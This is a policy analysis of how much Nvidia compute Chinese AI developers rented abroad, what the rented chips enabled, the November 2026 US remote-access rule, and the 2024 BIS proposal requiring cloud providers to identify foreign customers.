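The day after publishing its count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by another writer, Nick Corvino, who calculated how many chips China's AI systems would need for the work they do. The two writers did not compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and ChinaTalk took the agreement as a sign that it was on the right track.

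Corvino first estimated that inference for every chatbot, business customer, video generator, surveillance system and recommendation feed in China would keep about 237,000 H100e running continuously. The roughly 300 million ordinary users who send a few short queries a day would need only about 1,000 of these.

The largest item is business use of AI models through direct software connections, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organizations each used more than a trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) a year and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year. He assumed that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, so OpenAI alone would have needed about 41,000 H100e. He then added a rough allowance for other American companies and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the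 American total.

Deployed chips are not busy all the time, so Corvino divided the 237,000 by an assumed utilization of 55% and got 431,000.

For training, he began with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and multiplied them by 1.5, because he thought Chinese developers understate what they use. After adding the likely runs of about 20 laboratories and state bodies, along with models for video, images and driving, he reached 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that a training cluster works four months a year at 80% utilization, or 2,336 hours. The number of chips needed is therefore

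298,000,000 ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000.

Inference and training together require about 558,000 H100e. The last step turns this minimum into a total stock. Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, waiting for installation, idle between training runs or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The earlier steps yield about half a million H100e, and the final step divides that by 20%, which multiplies it by five. Dividing by 30% instead would give 1.9 million, and dividing by 10% would give 5.6 million. Corvino took the 20% from conversations and from figures that others commonly propose.

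The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 55% for inference already allows for quiet nights and gaps between requests, and the training cluster already sits idle for two-thirds of the year. Yet the 20% is supposed to be the share of all chips in use at a given moment, which covers the same idleness. Removing the overlap entirely would mean dividing only the compute in use by 20%. That compute is 237,000 H100e for inference and an average of about 34,000 for training, which gives 1.4 million, half the published figure. The two adjustments overlap only partly, so the right answer on Corvino's assumptions is probably between 1.4 and 2.8 million.

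This makes the agreement between the two articles weaker evidence than it seems. The demand estimate is also weak evidence of how much compute was rented. Subtracting the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk located inside China from Corvino's 2.8 million leaves 1 million, exactly the remote simulation's result. But across Corvino's full range, the remainder runs from less than 100,000 to 3.8 million. The subtraction also may not be valid, because Corvino describes his total as chips that China has bought and installed, which would exclude rented chips.

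### Between 670,000 and 9 million

In May 2026, King estimated upper and lower bounds on the compute that Chinese companies could be using through the cloud.

King calculated the upper bound by starting with the total number of advanced AI chips sold from 2022 through the end of 2025, which was about 20 million H100e according to Epoch AI's data. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute left 16 million, and subtracting what American frontier developers use at cloud companies left 11 million. Part of this belonged to a large group of Nvidia customers who are unnamed in the data. After sorting through them, King estimated that about 9 million H100e were available to rent.

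Chinese companies could have used that much only if they had rented every available chip in the world. The chip sales data don't rule out even this figure, which King calls outsized compared with what has been reported.

The lower bound of 670,000 H100e is the total of the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. Replacing the simulated figure in ChinaTalk's calculation with this bound gives a remote share of 27%. The bound misses rentals that nobody has noticed, but it can also be too high if it includes projects that were announced and never finished.

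King expresses rented compute as a boost to the compute China owns, which gives a higher percentage than its share of the total. A 60% boost means that rented chips supply 37.5% of the total (0.6 ÷ 1.6). King says ChinaTalk's million H100e would be a boost of at least 80%, or a share of at least 44%, but ChinaTalk's own figures give a boost of 56%. King evidently assumed that China owned less compute, perhaps by treating smuggled chips differently.

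Estimates from later in 2026 are in the same region:

- Grunewald wrote in November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half" of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's medians put the two at 52%.
- Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), a note by an American research firm, estimates that stopping remote access, smuggling and H200 sales would widen the American lead in compute from 6 times China's total to 12 times in 2027. If the American total stays the same, those three channels must supply half of what Chinese companies would otherwise have that year.
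- ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives remote access as about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out three weeks before the BIS rule.

The agreement among these numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because an error in shared data would affect several of them. ChinaTalk and King both used Epoch AI's chip data, King cites ChinaTalk, and Grunewald co-authored the CNAS smuggling estimate that ChinaTalk used.

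The estimates do show that renting was a major source of compute. Even ChinaTalk's low figure of 600,000 H100e exceeds all the compute that Nvidia and AMD legally sold to China from 2020 on. Licensed H200s had not changed this by November, when Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China. According to King, Washington had reportedly capped H200 licenses at 75,000 chips per customer, and ByteDance's one project with Aolani was to provide more computing speed than that many H200s. People who defended the renting as too small to matter were relying on deals like INF Tech's, which are not typical of the total.

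### What peak speed leaves out

All of these estimates use peak speed to convert different chips to a common unit. Peak speed is a reasonable first guide to how much training a chip can do, but a poor guide to how well it runs models for users.

This makes a large difference for the H20, which has fast memory. If each of China's 1.5 million H20s counted as one H100 instead of 0.15, China's total would rise to about 4.1 million H100 equivalents and the remote share would fall from 36% to 25%. This is only an illustration, because accounting for other chips' memory would also change the result. But chips inside China clearly supply more of the country's inference capacity than the 36% remote share implies.

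For training, by contrast, 36% is probably too low an estimate of the share abroad. Corvino notes that Chinese developers need their best chips for training, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, China had 116,000 H100e of H800s and 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips, or 568,000 in total, compared with more than a million H100e abroad. If all the chips abroad were at least as fast as the H800, nearly two-thirds of the strong Nvidia compute available to Chinese companies was outside China. Some of the rented chips were older A100s, so the real share is lower, but probably still well above 36%.

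Chinese chips may also be slower than advertised. ChinaTalk regards the real performance of Huawei's chips as an open question. If all the Chinese-made chips did half as much useful work as advertised, the remote share would rise to 43%.

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An H100 manages about two petaflops on 8-bit numbers and about one on 16-bit numbers, so the official figure equals about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit. The larger value would be close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk found inside China, and the smaller would suggest that ChinaTalk's count was far too high.

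A total also doesn't show whether the chips can work together. For a large training run, 10,000 chips scattered among 50 cloud companies can't do the job of 10,000 on one site. ChinaTalk argued that communication delays (latency) would probably also keep Chinese companies from using the remote pool for large-scale training. The same reader reasonably objected that chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data center during training, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters. The reader thought Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

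ChinaTalk's count of chips in China adds up purchases without subtracting chips that have burned out. Corvino thinks most of the chips China has acquired are idle at any moment, whereas a tenant paying about $3 an hour for each chip has a strong reason to keep it busy. Rented chips may therefore account for a larger share of the compute used than of the chips counted. Reserved clusters that were still under construction when ChinaTalk counted them could account for a smaller share.

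### Records that would narrow the range

Most of the uncertainty would disappear if the companies that rent out chips disclosed who used them. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. It considers neoclouds, smaller providers that specialize in AI chips, the least understood part of the market. It had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for compute, but did not know how many providers had agreed.

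A chip count for ByteDance's cluster in Johor would probably help more than any other single number, since ChinaTalk called that cluster the biggest variable in its estimate. Once INF Tech's chip count was public, for example, ChinaTalk could replace a guess with a narrow range. Nvidia also knows a good deal about where its chips went, and ChinaTalk wants the government to require the company to report who uses the chips in Southeast Asian neoclouds based outside the United States.

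Customs records can help separate rented chips from smuggled ones. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Any chips behind this gap of more than $3 billion went to China, so they could not have been available for rent in Malaysia. At $34,000 a chip, the average price Megaspeed paid, the gap would equal about 94,000 chips. But the trade category also includes ordinary servers, and countries record the origin of goods differently. Nanos and colleagues found a similar mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese records, and point out that such data leave out chips that stay in Malaysia for remote customers.

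Electricity supply provides a check on those figures. A data center can't run more chips than its power supply allows, and utilities and planning authorities know roughly how much each site can draw. Grunewald applies this test to a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all the data centers in Thailand together have only a few hundred. The same method could set an upper limit on the number of chips at each site in Johor, but it would not show who was using them.

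The November 2026 rule should produce some of the missing customer records. It requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Those records will cover the period after the rule, when some Chinese tenants may already have left. To learn how much Chinese companies rented before the rule, officials would also need the operators' old contracts and billing records.

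## What the rented chips did for Chinese AI developers

At least three leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, reportedly trained models on Nvidia chips outside China. The chips probably let them release strong models sooner than they could have with the hardware available in China. But most of the evidence comes from US officials or unnamed people in the industry, and the developers also had other ways to catch up.

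### Who trained models abroad

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia. Tan goes further, concluding that they seem to have relied mainly on remote access to chips there for their most advanced models. In December 2026, a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), called overseas renting a crucial workaround for Chinese developers who wanted to train cutting-edge models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent did not respond to Reuters.

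Other reports place the companies' chips in Southeast Asia but don't show whether the companies used them to train models, serve customers or both. The New York Times found that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described giant Malaysian data centers as a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies, according to Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026).

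For Moonshot, the evidence concerns one model, Kimi K3. In his July 2026 accusation against the company, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it had used GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models." The word "likely" suggests that he was inferring the chips' purpose. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The Information later reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Moonshot was also looking for more Blackwell chips for a much larger successor, Kimi K4, according to Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026).

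Some of Moonshot's chips may have been obtained illegally rather than rented abroad. The US government says the company bought Blackwell systems as well as renting time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). The disputed filings about Moonshot's rentals inside China cover 32 servers with B300 chips (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*), which would be only 256 chips at the usual eight per server. But nobody has published the number of servers Moonshot allegedly bought, so it isn't clear how much of K3's training took place on rented chips.

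Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Distillation means training a model on answers generated by a more capable one. If he is right, K3's performance came partly from Fable, and rented chips explain only some of Moonshot's progress.

The evidence for other developers is weaker. Tencent rented Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia, but reports on the deal don't link the chips to any model. INF Tech used its Jakarta cluster for financial and scientific AI, not for a general model to compete with the leading ones. People familiar with Z.AI, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, expect the November rule to delay its next flagship model, which implies the company was counting on chips abroad. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023, and none of this reporting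 describes it training a model abroad. V3 therefore shows that a Chinese developer could get close to the leading models without renting chips abroad, at least in 2024.

### How large a model a rented cluster can train

DeepSeek's figures for V3 provide a way to check Tan's claim that INF Tech's cluster was far too small to train a frontier model. At DeepSeek's efficiency, INF Tech could have repeated V3's 2.788 million chip-hours on its 5,760 H100e in

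2,788,000 ÷ 5,760 ≈ 484 hours, or about 20 days.

DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, and a less skilled team would need more time. But even if training took INF Tech three months, a startup with one rented cluster could have trained a model comparable to V3 from scratch, so Tan's claim is too strong for the models of late 2024.

It holds up much better for the models of 2026. Z.AI designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), more than four times as many as V3. Training compute depends on more than parameter count, so the table simply assumes a run 50 times as large as V3's. The last row shows a cluster at the threshold above which the November 2026 rule requires a license.

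| Cluster | Size (H100e) | Time for V3's run | Time for a run 50 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 90,000 | 31 hours | 65 days |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 5,760 | 20 days | 2.8 years |
| A cluster at the November threshold | 750 | 155 days | 21 years |

ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips would thus have been enough for a very large training run, but INF Tech's would not. The calculation favors ByteDance because it assumes that every chip works on one model and that a large cluster wastes no more time than a small one. ByteDance also wanted some of the capacity for its customers. If it had set aside half the chips for them, the run would have taken a little over four months.

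A larger cluster also lets a developer try again more often. If a training run takes two months instead of nearly three years, the company can find a mistake, fix it and start over within the year.

### Distance and data

When a reader challenged ChinaTalk's view that latency would rule out large training runs abroad, the two were probably thinking of different delays.

During training, thousands of chips each handle part of the model or part of the data. They have to combine their results at every step before starting the next, and chips that share a layer of the model may exchange results many times within a step. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so it takes half a microsecond to travel between chips 100 meters apart and at least 22 milliseconds to travel the roughly 4,500 kilometers between Beijing and Johor. If a training step required 1,000 exchanges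 one after another, travel time alone would add half a millisecond within one building and more than 22 seconds between the two cities, so chips that far apart would spend most of their time waiting.

But a developer in Beijing who rents a cluster in Johor doesn't have to spread the work this way, because all the chips, and the exchanges between them, are in Johor. The developer sends the training data there once, before the run. During the run, engineers send commands and receive progress reports, and a delay of a twentieth of a second makes no difference to them. At the end they download the model. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 40 minutes.

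The reader was therefore right about any single cluster. ChinaTalk's doubt makes more sense for all the chips rented abroad taken together, because sites in Johor, Jakarta and Osaka can't easily work as one machine. But a developer needs only one site that is large enough, and the ByteDance project was meant to provide one.

China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle for some kinds of training than for others. Language models learn mostly from text and code that anyone can collect, much of it from websites outside China. The limits matter more for records of what Chinese users type, watch and buy, which companies use to refine chatbots and build recommendation systems. A developer could do the first, largest stage of training in Malaysia and then refine the model on Chinese users' data in China.

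Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that companies can't import the chips but can export their data, train the model abroad, and "import it back." GDS owns part of a data center operator in Southeast Asia, so he has an interest in presenting this as routine, but his account matches the four engineers' trip to Kuala Lumpur.

### Serving users in China and abroad

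Distance matters little for a chatbot either, since users won't notice an extra twentieth of a second in an answer that takes several seconds to appear. The data limits matter more here than for training, because every question a user in Shanghai sends to a model in Johor leaves China, and a popular service would receive millions a day. Chinese companies also had their H20s at home for this work, so they had good reasons to serve users in China from chips in China and save the chips abroad for other purposes.

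One of those purposes was serving customers in other countries. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers earn little from text services at home and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. In September 2026 Alibaba's cloud business announced its first data center regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and an expansion in Malaysia (Ma 2026, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*). Ma quotes an analyst who attributes the expansion of Chinese cloud companies partly to customers' demand for AI and partly to stricter rules about keeping data within a country. Having chips abroad was an advantage for this business, and Chinese companies would have wanted data centers abroad even without export controls, though not necessarily as many.

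In 2026, Thailand approved an 842 billion baht (about $25 billion) TikTok infrastructure project, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). A data center expert told Yicai that Chinese internet companies had built in the region both to meet strong local demand and to get around the American chip ban. But someone in the AI chip industry said that if the data centers couldn't supply China, customers in the region would not be able to use all their output.

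ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100 equivalents abroad does not separate chips used for training from those used to serve users, and a tenant can switch a chip from one use to the other overnight.

### Whether Chinese chips could have done the work

By late 2026 Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's for some of the work of running models for users. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Live traffic is much better evidence than a manufacturer's advertised speed, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could train its next leading model on the same chips.

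Someone Graylin met in Shanghai called Huawei's chips "less than H100." Huawei compensates by linking thousands of them into one system. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models, and a much worse way to reduce the cost of each answer. So Chinese chips could run models for users, but probably at a higher cost than Nvidia's.

The larger obstacle was the supply of chips. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, Chinese manufacturers would have had to more than double their total output up to April 2026 to replace the chips abroad.

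Until Washington acted, the largest companies planned to keep using Nvidia chips. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4 billion) on them in 2027, according to one of Reuters' sources, and Alibaba planned to spend even more on Nvidia hardware overseas. After the November rule, Tencent considered moving up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance began similar shifts, partly toward chips they designed themselves. For more than a year, Beijing had been pressing these companies to buy Chinese chips, so their original budgets show how much they still preferred Nvidia's.

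Reuters' sources said Chinese production could not keep up with the new demand. Some of that shortage was recent. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for many designers, suspended some orders from Chinese customers after the new US rules closed a route that had let them avoid individual licenses. If Washington had stopped the renting a year or two earlier without also restricting this manufacturing, Chinese companies might have found replacements somewhat more easily, though those chips would have been worse than the rented ones.

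### The first weeks under the November rule

If Chinese companies depended heavily on rented chips, restricting rentals should have had visible effects. SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). That would rent about 155,000 Blackwell chips for three years at $3.09 per chip per hour, the price Tencent's supplier Datasection appears to have charged. It would rent about 67,000 at $7.19, the market price of a B300 in late November. Either number is large compared with the known rental deals.

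But the total doesn't measure Chinese demand alone. The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. The disruption could therefore include delayed orders from companies with no Chinese tenants, such as a Malaysian bank.

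Some sellers have also been stricter than the rule requires. They refuse to supply smaller cloud companies if any of the capacity will go to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The rule allows data centers to supply Chinese companies without a license below its threshold. Some of the delayed business may resume once suppliers understand the rule and BIS begins to issue licenses.

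Lenders and data center operators reacted quickly. Banks put loans for related projects on hold, and operators with Chinese tenants reportedly tried to sell their Nvidia chips. One company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients asked to extend its loans, and Yicai reports that the lenders delayed, citing due diligence. This is good evidence that those operators depended on Chinese customers, but weaker evidence that the customers depended on the operators, because tenants with other options could also leave a data center half empty.

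Rental prices moved less. The Business Times reports that the hourly price of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. Few chips had come back onto the market, because data centers that already served large Chinese tenants could keep doing so until February 17, 2027. Operators in Asia were also approaching American customers to replace the Chinese ones. If the American customers rent the chips, prices may stay fairly steady even after many Chinese tenants leave.

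Chinese developers' own statements are more direct evidence of what the chips did for them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule on November 18, "It sets everyone back in China." His admission is more credible because executives usually have reason to reassure investors. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity.

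Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. Z.AI still hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but one person familiar with the matter said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On November 23, the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, better design can make up for some of the missing compute.

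People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to compute abroad. If training time depended only on the amount of compute, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's compute was outside China. This estimate is rough because the forecast is anonymous and Moonshot could also choose a smaller model or find better methods. K4's release date should make the forecast fairly easy to check. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule K4 would appear in January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centers. KIberblick expects K4 around the middle of 2027 if Moonshot loses its chips abroad.

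## The January 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

On January 29, 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained certain large AI models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*). The rule would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia servers, and the bureau does not appear to have finalized it.

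### Two executive orders and an emergency law

The proposal carried out two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It addressed hackers who rented American servers to steal data or attack infrastructure, then moved to other servers before investigators could obtain records. Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, and gave the department the power to restrict accounts.

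President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on AI, followed on October 30, 2023. Biden wanted cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. He also wanted foreign resellers of American cloud services to check their own customers.

Both presidents relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In letters to Congress, the White House tied both orders to the same emergency, which President Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity (White House, 2021; White House, *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, 2023).

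The emergency law let BIS regulate the sale of computing time without treating it as an export, which BIS had said in a 2009 opinion it was not. But BIS could go only as far as the two orders did, and they dealt with American cloud companies and cyberattacks.

### Who counted as a provider

The proposal defined a provider as any "United States person" that offered infrastructure as a service. The term included American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anyone located in the United States. The service could be a small share of a machine or a "bare-metal" server reserved for one customer, so an American company renting out a whole cluster would have been covered.

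The proposed rule applied to data centers anywhere in the world if an American company ran them directly or through a foreign branch, which is legally part of the same company. BIS excluded foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies. Several companies and groups had asked for this in 2021, arguing that Trump's order concerned American cloud services and not those of foreign subsidiaries. An American cloud company might therefore have had to identify a Chinese customer at a data center it owned in Johor, but not if its Malaysian subsidiary owned the servers and signed the contract.

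### What providers had to collect and check

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. For a foreign customer, it had to obtain

- the customer's name, address and place of use
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer used the account, with the time of each visit.

The provider then had to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. The program also had to cover what the provider would do if verification failed, including when it would refuse or close an account. Providers had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

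If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners. BIS defined these as individuals who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it, and asked the public what substantial control should mean. The headquarters rule, by contrast, follows ownership up to the parent company. If Alibaba had rented from an American cloud through the kind of shell company it used at Megaspeed, the provider might have recorded an executive's name but not Alibaba's, though a careful provider would presumably have made the connection.

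Most of this information would have stayed with the provider. Each year, the provider would have sent Commerce a certification describing the program, its customer base in other countries, its foreign resellers, and the customers it had failed to verify. Investigators who wanted a particular customer's records would have had to request them. Providers also would not have had to report in the certification how many chips each customer rented, so it would not have answered the question ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers.

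A provider could have avoided the identification program by running an approved program to detect and prevent abuse of its services, but it would still have had to report AI training.

### Foreign resellers

Some customers buy cloud capacity to resell it. Under the proposal, an American provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own identification program, and the provider had to give Commerce a copy of that program within ten days of a request. The provider had to end the relationship within 30 days if it learned that a reseller was neglecting its checks and had not fixed the problem.

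The proposal would have helped in cases like the Chinese tenders that Reuters reviewed. A local intermediary with an Amazon account would have had to establish who its customer was, such as Shenzhen University, and Amazon would have been responsible for making sure that it did.

### Reports on large AI models

A provider had 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The duty applied if the provider knew about the training or was aware of a high probability of it. If a reseller's customer did the training, the reseller had to report it to the American provider, which then had to pass the report to Commerce.

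The report had to name the customer and its ultimate owner, and give the planned dates of the training run, the type of chip and the estimated number of operations. It also had to describe how the customer protected the finished model from theft and list any relevant security breaches in the past four years.

BIS did not say how large a model had to be to count. It planned to publish technical conditions later, possibly including a training-compute threshold. Until then, under Biden's order, a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in one data center with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

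DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen well below that. Its training took 2.788 million chip-hours, and even if each chip had run constantly at its peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, the total would have been

2,788,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵,

or a fifth of the limit. INF Tech's Jakarta cluster, at 5,760 H100e, has a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly a ninth of the minimum. ByteDance's planned 90,000 H100e in Malaysia would reach 1.8 × 10²⁰. Counted in 16-bit operations, which chips perform half as fast, even that cluster would fall just short. So with the stopgap numbers, an American cloud company would have reported only the very largest foreign customers.

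The provider did not need permission before training began. Commerce could ask for more information after receiving a report, but the reporting section did not give it the power to stop the training.

### The power to restrict accounts

Under the proposal, Commerce could restrict accounts through two "special measures." The first allowed the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit customers in a country from opening or keeping accounts, or to set conditions on those accounts, if many people there offered or obtained American cloud services for cyberattacks. The second applied to a particular foreign person who used American cloud services for cyberattacks or supplied them to attackers.

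The Secretary first had to consult the heads of other departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and consider whether the measure would put American cloud companies at a serious disadvantage. A measure lasted up to a year unless the Secretary extended it, and providers had at least 180 days to comply.

The proposal defined malicious cyber activity as attempts to compromise the security or operation of computers, networks or data. Training a chatbot doesn't qualify, so Commerce couldn't have used the measure for individuals against ByteDance just for training one. Under the measure for countries, however, Commerce could have closed American clouds to every customer in China, including companies with no connection to any attack, if the Secretary had found that enough attackers there used those clouds. Nothing in the proposal suggests that BIS was planning this, and doing it to block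 AI training would have stretched a power that Trump created to stop hackers.

### The same customer in two clouds

If a Chinese AI company had rented 1,000 Nvidia chips directly from an American cloud provider, the proposal would have required the provider to verify the company's identity, keep records on it, and report any training run above a size limit to be set later. The company could have kept renting unless Commerce imposed a special measure, so the rule would mainly have made the rental easier to see.

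Now suppose the Chinese company rents the same number of chips from a Malaysian company that owns them. Under the rule, it could have done so as before, without anyone having to record its name for the US government. The Malaysian company is not a United States person, and its servers are neither in the United States nor owned by an American. It also isn't a foreign reseller, because it bought hardware rather than an account with an American cloud. Nvidia and the American company that built the servers would have had no duties under the rule, because they sold equipment rather than computing time.

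The table includes two arrangements that fall between these cases.

| Who rents to the Chinese company | Identity checks | Report on large AI training | Special measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| A Malaysian reseller with an American cloud account | Yes, by the reseller | Yes, through the American company | Possible |
| An American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, with its own servers | No | No | No |
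| A Malaysian company, with its own servers | No | No | No |

Indosat, Aolani and Datasection all belong in the last row, although Indosat is Indonesian and Datasection is Japanese. The rule would therefore not have covered the three best-documented Blackwell deals. ByteDance's Johor cluster is harder to classify, because Oracle is American but might have operated there through a subsidiary.

In *CSET IaaS KYC RFI Response*, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned BIS that neither executive order let it impose duties on foreign cloud companies. They said a customer could therefore avoid the checks by renting from one, and urged BIS to persuade allied governments to adopt similar rules.

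### What companies and researchers told BIS

Commerce had first asked for comments on Trump's order in September 2021. It received 21 and answered many of them in the 2024 proposal. The proposal left out foreign subsidiaries, would let each provider design checks to suit its own risks, and dropped the idea of verifying national identification numbers, which BIS considered too burdensome. BIS estimated that the rule would cost American companies between about $271,000 and $171 million a year, assuming 20 minutes of work for each new account. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know whether the rule would apply to 25 companies or more than 1,800.

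According to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* (2024), Microsoft and Google Cloud asked Commerce to retreat from the proposal, arguing that they already had measures against abuse. Eleven trade associations wrote in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that attackers would give false information and that a study by a presidential advisory committee had found identity checks unlikely to reduce abuse. BIS had heard a similar objection in 2021 but did not directly answer it in the proposal.

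The objection is strong for a hacker who needs one server for an afternoon and can pay with a stolen card, but weaker for an AI company that wants thousands of chips for three years. The company has to negotiate a contract and pay large bills, so it would be much harder for it to stay anonymous, though it could still use a shell company.

The associations preferred the alternative, a program to detect abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) also favored it, but asked BIS to specify what such a program must contain and to give companies a fair process before withdrawing approval. Such a program looks for suspicious behavior, which wouldn't include a Chinese company training a language model on chips it pays to rent. It might have caught more hackers than identity checks would, but it would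 have revealed less about ordinary Chinese customers.

The most serious legal objection to the proposal was that its AI reports would force many cloud companies to break the Stored Communications Act. Under that law, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a company that sells computing to the public hand over customer records. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, made this objection in *CDT Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024), arguing that a general emergency power could not override such a specific law. It asked BIS to drop the reports or limit them to companies that the law doesn't cover. BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, pointed to the same conflict.

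This objection did not apply to the identity checks, since providers would have kept those records themselves. But the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the checks a privacy risk. It argued that companies would probably collect passports even from Americans, to verify their nationality, and that the stored documents would attract the hackers whom the rule was supposed to deter. The group wanted providers to destroy Americans' documents promptly and to keep less information about foreigners, and for less time.

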